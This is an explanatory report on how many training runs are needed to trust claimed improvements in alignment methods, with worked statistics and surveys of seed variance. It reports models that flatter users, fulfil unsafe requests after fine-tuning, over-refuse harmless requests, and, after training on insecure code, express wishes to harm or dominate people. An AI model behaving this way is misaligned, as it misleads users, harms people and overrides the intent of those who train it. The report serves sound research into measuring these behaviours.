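# How many training runs are needed to trust a claimed improvement in alignment methods

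## Why one training run can mislead

An alignment method is a procedure for training an AI model to behave as its developers intend, for example to refuse dangerous requests or to tell users the truth instead of flattering them. To evaluate a new method, researchers usually train one model with it and one without it, give both the same safety test, and report the difference in scores. But training involves chance, so running exactly the same procedure twice produces two different models with different scores. A better score can therefore come from a better method or from a lucky run. To tell which, researchers need to know how much scores vary between runs of the same method.

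### Training a model and scoring its behaviour

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

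Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, post-trained models in three common stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts with answers to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives it pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scoring rule assigns each answer a reward, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. An alignment method changes part of this pipeline, for example by adding examples of honest answers, replacing the preference pairs or altering the reward. In this report, "method" always means the procedure, and a "training run" is one complete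 execution of it, which produces one trained model.

A typical safety score is the rate of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. A researcher collects prompts that push a model to agree with the user, and a judge, often another language model, labels each of the model's answers sycophantic or not. *SyPS* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic if it uncritically endorses the user's belief or framing when it should have given an independent assessment. The sycophancy rate is the share of scored answers labeled sycophantic.

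The measured rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the prompts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on models saved after each stage of training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when challenged, the second measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, and the third checks for advice that protects the user's self-image. The finished version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, scored 45.7%, 93.5% and 74.0% on these tests. Yang and colleagues used such scores to dispute the common belief that preference training (DPO and its relatives) is the main cause of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Each comparison was between just two saved models. The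 overall pattern is somewhat more credible because it held across three model families, but none of the nine comparisons shows how much the score would have changed if the developer had repeated the same training stage.

### What a seed fixes

Software generates random-looking numbers with an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The sequence controls different things in different kinds of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught several models to reason in Greek with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. Their seed set the starting values of part of the adapters and the order of the training data.

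In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects the answers a model trains on, because the model generates them itself. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train small models to locate items on a computer screen. The seed selected 8,000 training prompts, set their order, and controlled the random sampling of the model's answers during training. All three runs started from the same saved model, so they differed only in their seed.

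The effects of these small choices build up during training. Every update starts from the weights that earlier updates left behind, so a different first batch alters each later step. In reinforcement learning, the altered model also writes different answers and learns from the different rewards they earn. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared small models that differed in their starting weights, in their data order, or in both. Changing only the starting weights produced 93% as much spread in final loss (the prediction error that training reduces) as changing both, and changing only the data order produced 88% as much. These percentages are rough because each condition had only five models, but the two sources of variation clearly do not just add up.

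Changing the seed may also vary less of the training process than a reader assumes. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that read images, used the same data order for every seed, so it describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

Even with a fixed seed, two runs can give different results. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces, computes them in parallel, and can combine them in a different order each time. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a widely used training library, this happens by default in the fast versions of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. Researchers can force a fixed order for many operations,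 but this often slows training.

The rounding differences are tiny at first. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that, with every other factor held constant, weights diverged within 100 steps on GPUs but were still identical after 10,000 steps on ordinary processors. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) saw the same divergence in language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. In short test runs of post-training with the same base model and seed, the losses agreed for two steps and separated at the third.

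A separate seed comes into play at test time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software draws one, and this seed fixes the draws. Changing it yields new answers from the same weights. The resulting movement in the score belongs to evaluation noise, the variation in one fixed model's score that comes from the choice of prompts, the sampled answers and the judge. (On GPUs even this seed is not the whole story. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, gave image generators the same prompt and seed and usually got a different picture when the software processed several requests together.)

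Researchers can remove sampling noise from evaluation by always taking the model's most likely next word, but the differences between training runs remain. When they do sample, both kinds of randomness affect the score, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that they compound. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, reports variation across training runs and variation across evaluation seeds in separate tables. "Three seeds" in a paper can refer to either kind, so readers should check which one the researchers varied.

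### Thirty per cent against twenty-four

Suppose a researcher trains one model with an established method A and another with a new method B. The first gives sycophantic answers to 30% of prompts and the second to 24%. The effect size, or the difference between the two rates, is 6 percentage points. We can ignore evaluation noise for now by assuming the test has unlimited prompts.

To learn how much luck affected the 30%, the researcher trains with method A four more times, changing only the seed, and gets 26%, 35%, 33% and 26%. The mean of the five scores is 30%. The standard deviation describes their typical distance from that mean. To compute it, the researcher squares each score's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by the number of runs minus one, and takes the square root. The result, about 4 points, estimates method A's run-to-run standard deviation. A single run gives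 no information about spread, so the formula is undefined and divides zero by zero.

The standard error measures how precisely the five runs estimate the method's long-run average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here about 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error by a method that would capture the true average in about 95% of repeated experiments. For small samples, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends Student's *t* distribution, which widens the range because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. With five runs, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the measured average, from about 25% to 35%.

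Now go back to the original comparison, with one run of each method, and assume that both methods have a run-to-run standard deviation of 4 points. Luck enters the gap twice, once through each model. For independent runs the squared standard deviations add, so the gap has a standard deviation of

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

If chance variation follows a bell curve and the two methods are equally good, a gap of at least 6 points in either direction still appears about 29% of the time. This probability is the p-value. It is not the probability that method B is useless, which also depends on how plausible the method was beforehand. The 6-point gap is mild evidence for B, but the 95% interval for the true difference runs from 5 points against B to 17 points in its favour.

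By convention, researchers declare a difference between two methods when the p-value falls below 5%. If the methods do not actually differ, this threshold is meant to produce a false positive in at most one comparison in twenty. With one run of each method, the gap would have to exceed 11 points to meet the threshold. Such a strict requirement lowers power, the probability that a planned comparison detects a real improvement of a given size. If method B really does lower the rate by 6 points, a pair of single runs will show it ahead by more than 11 points only about 18% of the time. More runs raise the power, and a later section gives the formula for how many are needed.

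### Why ten times as many prompts does not help

Testing on more prompts costs far less than training more models, so the obvious response is to run a larger test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is about 1.4 points for each model's rate and 2 points for the gap, so the 95% interval for the gap is 2.1 to 9.9 points, well above zero. With 10,000 prompts per model, the interval narrows to 4.8 to 7.2 points.

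These intervals are correct, but they describe only the two models tested. Using more prompts measures each model's own rate more precisely, but it doesn't show what rate method A's next model would have had. In the invented reruns, that rate ranged from 26% to 35%. Drawing several answers to each prompt, which Miller also recommends for reducing noise, has the same limit.

The table below adds evaluation noise to the example and keeps the run-to-run standard deviation at 4 points. The last column gives the result when a researcher applies the usual 5% threshold but treats prompts as the only source of randomness.

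| Prompts per model | 95% interval for the gap between the two models | Equal methods differ by 6 points or more | Equal methods declared different when the test counts only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 to 9.9 points | 32% of the time | 52% of the time |
| 10,000 | 4.8 to 7.2 points | 29% of the time | 83% of the time |
| Unlimited | exactly 6 points | 29% of the time | always |

Testing on ten times as many prompts barely changes how often luck alone produces the gap, but it makes false positives more common. Two models from separate runs almost always differ a little, and a large enough test will detect any difference. The researcher then credits the method with a difference caused by variation between runs.

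Before they thought to vary the seed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged one recipe worse than another if it scored lower. This assumed that a recipe would get the same score if they trained it again. But changing only the seed moved their score by more than any change of data or recipe they had tried. They compare repeating a run with a new seed to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

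### The run is the unit of replication

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. It means treating repeated measurements of the same animal as though they came from separate animals. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) imagine a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each gives ten numbers, as does weighing five brains of each sex once, but only the second design can test whether the sexes differ. No later analysis can make up for having measured only one animal of each sex.

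*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. The observational unit is the entity from which measurements come. In alignment research, the treatment is the method, which a researcher applies to a whole training run and never to a single test answer, so the run is the experimental unit and the answers are observations of it. The sample size is therefore the number of runs, because, as Lazic and colleagues write, "sample size is where you randomise".

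Their survey covers a closely parallel case, in which animal experiments treat the parents and measure the offspring. Only 22% of the published studies they sampled had repeated the right unit, while 46% had counted each offspring as a separate experiment, and the rest gave too little information to judge. Krishnamachari describes a similar mistake in computing, where a student simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of one million, although the experiment produced a single unit observed a million times.

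So to support a claim about a method, a researcher must repeat the training run itself. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) explicitly adopts this rule and applies it to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. It treats several checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. Using a second judge or a fresh sample of answers doesn't increase the number of runs either.

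Whether new training runs are needed depends on the claim. A company choosing which of two finished models to release only needs to compare those two, so a larger test is the right choice. A paper that recommends a method to other developers is predicting how it will work on models nobody has trained yet, which takes new runs to support, and few papers have them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies cognitive biases in language models, attributes the rarity of comparisons across several seeds to the cost of fine-tuning large models.

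## How far scores move when only the seed changes

The 4-point standard deviation in the sycophancy example was invented. On ordinary tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, measured standard deviations range from less than a tenth of a point to 35 points. They depend on the model, the task and the training settings, so a researcher can't safely reuse a figure from another paper.

### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

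Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a language model that researchers adapted to each new task by fine-tuning. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained its 340-million-weight version on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They varied only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, which held 0.0006% of the weights. For three of the tasks, they combined 25 orders with 25 sets of starting values, giving 625 runs per task, and they did 225 runs for the fourth.

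The standard deviation across seeds was 6.1, 6.9 and 10.1 points on the three tasks with few training examples, and 0.28 points on the fourth, which has 67,000 examples.

The best runs scored far above the typical ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best run reached 77.3%, while two earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model and set-up. On a paraphrase task, the best BERT run scored 91.4, ahead of the published scores of three newer models (89.2, 90.9 and 90.9). Dodge and colleagues got these scores by trying more seeds, without improving the method. A researcher who compares the best of many runs of one method with a single run of another can therefore produce a large "improvement" from luck alone.

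Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. The standard deviation of the score across seeds ranged from 0.07 points on a task with abundant data to 18.2 points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE. (They call these figures variances, but their formula takes the square root.) Individual answers can also change when the overall score barely does. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, yet two models that differed only in their seed gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

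### One Greek recipe, trained three times

These models are small and old, and larger ones might vary less between seeds. The largest model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos taught to reason in Greek, Qwen3.6-35B, has 36 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for each word. The original model scored 77.2% on 1,000 Greek questions in maths, commonsense and logic, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5%. For several weeks the researchers blamed the training data for the lower scores and built five more datasets to fix it, but none helped. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed.

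| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning | Length of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

When only the seed changed, the average score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7, while the largest effect the researchers had been trying to explain was 6.3 points. They dropped five conclusions they had already written down. One concerned a scheme for selecting training examples with well-structured reasoning, which scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for the same number of examples chosen at random.

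The weak run lost most on logic, where a model must call a statement true, false or unknown, and it often failed to follow the requested answer format. In one recipe, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two classes, because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown". A small shift in a default answer can therefore change a benchmark score a lot, even if the model's ability has barely changed.

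The language of the reasoning hardly varied between the three retrained models. All three reasoned in Greek, while the original model wrote none of its 1,000 reasoning texts in Greek. The retrained models agree partly because a share of 100% cannot rise. The length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability because it had room to vary. It stayed between 132 and 152 words, compared with a median of 1,010 for the original model, so one run would have been enough to detect the change.

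However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Effects smaller than the 7.7-point range can still be real. A 6.9-point difference between training schedules was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0008) because Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

### A repair that worked in some runs

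Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites by viewing screenshots and clicking. On a copy of a job site, the agent failed to turn on the remote-work filter because it misread the filter as already on. They trained it to make the missing click, then counted how often it did so in attempts held out from training.

An earlier draft of Sahu and Pandey's paper reported no successes in 14 trials across four training attempts and concluded that training could not fix this fault. When they ran one of those updates with five seeds, the success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, compared with 0.05 for the untrained agent. They retracted the claim, since a single run could have suggested anything from total failure to a nearly complete repair. Results varied much less for another repair, which taught the agent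 to stop once it had placed an order. Its mean success rate over five seeds was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

To find out where the variation came from, they trained 24 models for each of three repairs, combining three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the remote-work filter, the choice of batch accounted for 48%, and most of the rest was explained by neither the batch nor the seed. Two training runs of one identical configuration scored 0.05 and 0.86. *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of memory-saving fine-tuning, also found that changing the seed added little variation, though its scores varied much less overall. The spread was 0.24 points across runs with one fixed seed and 0.25 across runs with different seeds.

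So the seed is often just a convenient way to get another run, and fixing it would not have made either result repeatable.

### Self-training, checked against an untrained model

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited several methods that train a model on its own answers, without any new human data. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. To measure how much results vary without a change to the model, they first ran the same evaluation twice on a copy that hadn't been trained with these methods. Even with no random sampling of answers, the model failed nine of 200 maths problems in the second run that it had solved in the first, and solved six that it had failed.

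Verdicts changed mainly because the software processed many requests together. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled 128 answers to each problem and compared success rates. By that measure, one problem counted as forgotten and none as learned for the untrained model.

Three models were trained with each of the main methods, changing only the seed, to measure how much training itself varies. In majority-vote self-training, the model answers each question eight times and trains on the answers that agree with the most common one. Across the three seeds, this changed accuracy on a set of maths problems by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. On AIME, a harder maths competition, the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7. The average change was close to zero on both tests, but a report based on only the first seed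 would have shown gains on both.

The results of two other methods varied much less between seeds. STaR, which trains the model only on reasoning that reached the known correct answer, gained 5.6 to 6.9 points on the first set. Imitating a stronger model gained 13.0 to 15.8 points on AIME.

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. The three runs used the same questions in the same order, and their majority votes were almost equally accurate in the first round. The models then collapsed into endless repetition after one, two and three updates, respectively. This configuration failed with all three seeds, but a researcher who tested each model after one update would have found one broken model and two that still worked.

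### Why some spreads are large

Small training sets are the most familiar cause of this spread, but they don't explain all of it. With little data, training makes fewer updates, and each example has more influence on the result. The three noisy tasks in the BERT study had between 2,500 and 8,600 examples. Across 13 tasks, however, Zhou and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training-set size and spread, and one task with a fairly large training set had a standard deviation of 12 points.

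A small test adds its own noise. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine finished reasoning models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst instability on tests of 30 and 40 questions. Those seeds controlled only the sampling of answers, not the training. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) evaluated the same models four times and found standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 to 0.6 points on the larger MATH test.

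The variances of the two kinds of noise add, as they did for the two models in the earlier example. If training contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and a small test contributes 6, scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3 points. Nearly all of that comes from the test, and more answers per question would remove much of it. More answers would not reduce the noise in Sahu and Pandey's scores, because their repeated evaluations of one fixed model gave the same result every time.

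Unstable optimisation is harder to fix. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, can make the outcome depend on the seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, for training classifiers to spot unsafe prompts. With learning rates fixed in advance, the two methods' spreads over 15 seeds differed fivefold, and LoRA had a tail of bad runs. With better-chosen rates, every LoRA run scored within one point of full fine-tuning's median. A comparison at the original rates would partly have measured how well those rates suited each method.

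Training can also be near a tipping point, where slight differences decide whether it succeeds. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes Llama-2 models trained on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The model trained with one seed did no worse than normal, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed. Sahu and Pandey suggest a related reason why their repair was erratic. The untrained agent made the right click in only 1.4% of sampled answers at the relevant moments, so training had to build the behaviour from almost nothing. A different agent learned the same click much more reliably.

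The evidence doesn't show that any one source of randomness causes most of the variation, so researchers can't count on removing most of it by holding one source fixed. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which starting weights mattered more than data order and another in which the reverse was true. Dodge and colleagues found the two about equal. Banerjee and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different network. Scores can also vary between runs of methods that train no weights. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of up to 5 points across repeated runs of an automated search for better prompts.

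### Failed runs and lopsided scores

Many of the largest spreads come from a few failed runs, while the other runs agree closely. Some of the BERT models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The 18-point figure for RoBERTa on RTE probably has the same cause. Three runs near 84% and two near 47% would give the mean and standard deviation that Zhou and colleagues report. Their models averaged 84% on GLUE's version of RTE, and 47% is roughly the score for always giving the less common answer.

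When scores fall into two clusters, almost no runs score near the average. Sahu and Pandey's ten runs of the remote-work repair clustered near 0.09 and 0.80. Their test for two separate peaks gave *p* = 0.07, so ten runs are not enough to confirm two peaks, but a typical run near the middle looks unlikely.

A single lucky run can also distort the average. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model 16 times with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. In one condition, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run reached 80%. That run accounts for more than 90% of the total gain, and the other 15 improved by about 0.4 points on average.

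A few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If 30% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and the method will look stable. The Greek study nearly missed a failure this way. With only seeds 42 and 44, its standard deviation would have been 0.1 points instead of 4.4.

### Where the spread is small

Run-to-run variation is often modest when the training settings are stable and the score averages over many questions. In pretraining, *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained small models five times per setting and found very little variation in final loss, except at the highest learning rates, where some runs never recovered from loss spikes.

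Reinforcement learning scores can also vary little between runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a margin of ±0.02 on final performance, based on three independent runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion weights, and about half a point or less for those with 32 billion. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, partly because scores were averaged over six maths tests with 32 answers to each question. *DAGent* (2026), which trained agents to do online research, reports variation of less than 1.6 points on each of three tests.

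In other kinds of training, *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) found at most 1.2 points of spread in a small Gemma model, and 0.1 on its largest test. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) measured 0.9 to 1.6 points for LoRA on four tasks, while a less stable method's scores ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% on a fifth. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-weight model to write database queries, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points with full fine-tuning and 6.3 with the smallest LoRA adapter.

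| Study | Model and training | What changed between runs | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large, fine-tuning | Final layer's starting weights, data order | 625 or 225 per task | 6.1 to 10.1 on small datasets, 0.28 on a large one |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuning | Seed | 5 per task | 0.07 to 18.2 |
| *How Small Can You Go?* | 60M weights, fine-tuning | Seed | 3 | 0.8 (full), 6.3 (smallest LoRA) |
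| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | Seed | 3 | 0.9 to 1.6 on four tasks |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | Gemma 4 E2B, self-training | Seed | 3 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| *AQLoRA* | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | Seed | 3 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* | 7B model that reads images | Seed, with data order fixed | 3 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B, GRPO | Seed | 3 | 0.46 and 0.44 |
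| *DAGent* | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | Adapter's starting weights, data order | 3 | Below 1.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7B and 32B, reinforcement learning | Seed | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 (7B), about 0.5 or less (32B) |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, majority-vote self-training | Seed | 3 | 3.5 on the first maths set |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B, LoRA | Adapter's starting weights, data order | 3 | 4.4 |
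| Sahu and Pandey | 35B web agent, remote-work repair | Seed | 5 | 35 |

Scores can vary widely between seeds even for large models, since the largest spread in the table belongs to a model with 35 billion weights. Most rows are based on only three runs, so even if scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the listed figure. The table probably contains too few unstable methods, because researchers often report several seeds to show that their own method is reliable.

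Whether a given spread matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. In the database-query study, average scores ranged from 31% for the smallest adapter to 70% for full fine-tuning, so three seeds were enough to establish that full fine-tuning was better. A 2-point gain is harder to establish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, rejects such a gain if it rests on a single seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* used three seeds and made a much better case for its new method, which beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six paired comparisons.

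Smaller leads often disappear. On one model, the method proposed in *AQLoRA* led its rival by 1.1 points with the first seed but by 0.3 points over three seeds, because the first seed was the rival's worst. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compared four training set sizes and initially found that errors fell steadily as the amount of data increased. The drop from one size to the next was statistically significant in one case, across the 1,000 test items. With three new seeds, the average results for the four sizes differed by one test item.

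## How far safety behaviour moves between runs

Alignment methods are mostly meant to change a model's defaults, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or helps with it. In the Greek study, a small shift in a default answer moved a score by many points, so we might expect safety scores to vary between runs too. Few researchers have repeated safety training often enough to measure this. The available figures suggest a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 4 points for refusal rates when the base model stays the same. A new base model adds more variation and changes which attacks succeed.

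### Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues measured how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. An automated judge counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

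In every combination, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original model. One run would have been enough to find the effect, but not to measure its size. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending on the seed. If scores follow a bell curve, a 9-point range across five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, close to the 4 points in the invented sycophancy example.

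This figure overstates the usual spread because it comes from the widest of many cases. It probably also includes some evaluation noise from sampled answers. But with 440 prompts, sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most 2 points, which would leave about 3.3 points attributable to training.

The smaller effects in the study depended more on the random seed. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, made the Llama models more harmful on average. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one model per setting could have concluded the opposite. Two earlier papers had disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning makes models more or less harmful. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, average harmfulness rose or stayed level with more training.

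They also evaluated one fine-tuned model five times, and its scores generally varied more than the original model's did. So a researcher who measures evaluation noise on the original model will probably underestimate it for the fine-tuned models being compared.

A gap between repeated runs sometimes comes mostly from the test rather than the training. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, studied a defence meant to preserve refusals if someone later fine-tunes the model on harmful data. They trained two models with the same version of the defence. After a simulated attack, one refused 20% of harmful requests and the other refused 40%. The test had only ten prompts, so the difference was two answers. If both models had a true refusal rate of 30%, sampling alone would give the gap between them a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. We therefore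 can't use these two runs to estimate how much the training varies.

The second run was worth doing because it changed how the defence compared with a simpler rival. On a summary score that combines harm and refusals, the defence got 72 in one run and 81 in the other, while the rival got 82 in its only run. The defence looks clearly worse if it scores 72 but about equal if it scores 81. Akram and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the methods on this score. They estimate that about forty prompts per method would be enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 50% from one of 20%.

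The side effects of safety training may vary more between runs than its main benefit. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, with three recipes and two seeds per recipe. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for the rate of harmful answers but 8.0 points for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look dangerous). A rate near zero has little room to vary, which may explain part of the difference. The paper's main effects were much larger than these gaps, so two seeds were enough to support them. A claim that one recipe refuses harmless requests 5 points less often than another would need more runs.

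Researchers sometimes repeat training only for their own method. *HARC* (2026) retrained its safety method with three seeds and found little variation on Llama under four kinds of attack, but it used a single seed for every competing method. If two methods both have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with one run each. Averaging three runs of the new method reduces this to 1.15σ, and averaging three runs of both reduces it to 0.82σ. With only one run of the competing method, a lucky or unlucky result can still decide the comparison, and the new method's narrow error bars don't include that variation.

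### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and some of these models then expressed a wish to harm or dominate people when asked ordinary questions. In the follow-up post *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, members of the team warned that the strength of the effect differs between models trained identically except for the seed, and they recommended training "at least a couple models for every training setup". A second run was inexpensive, since one such run on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $32.

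In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights, using two seeds. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse. They tested the effect for significance separately for each seed.

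Two very large models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds. Three models showed it with only one seed, and six showed it with neither. The paper's summary table lists seven in the last group, but Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed, so it can't be classified.

A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with another do not show that the seeds differ. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting a stable effect, exactly one of two tests will be significant half the time, even if the seed makes no difference. Schreiber and Goldstein call the three split results inconsistent, which suggests that the seed determines whether a model becomes misaligned, but the splits alone do not show this.

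The right test compares the two effects with each other. Each effect and its p-value give a standard error, and the two standard errors combine in the same way as the standard deviations in the sycophancy example. The last column below gives the approximate result. For two models, the paper reports only that the second p-value is below 0.001, so the calculation assumes the same standard error for both seeds.

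| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 | p-value for the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (*p* = 0.051) | +2.06 (*p* < 0.001) | about 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (*p* = 0.205) | +2.29 (*p* = 0.010) | about 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (*p* = 0.192) | +1.00 (*p* < 0.001) | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.37 (*p* = 0.038) | about 0.005 |

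None of the three split models shows a clear difference between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B counts as split only because one p-value was 0.051 instead of 0.049. The strongest sign of a real difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper lists as showing no emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code made this model slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. Even this difference could be luck, because if seeds had no effect, the smallest p-value among eleven models would still be 0.005 or lower about 5% of the time.

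Two runs also give little information about how often fine-tuning produces the effect. If a model became misaligned in half of all runs, both runs would show it a quarter of the time, and neither would a quarter of the time. The paper's headline figure of 17% is the share of models that passed two significance tests, not the chance that a particular fine-tuning run goes wrong.

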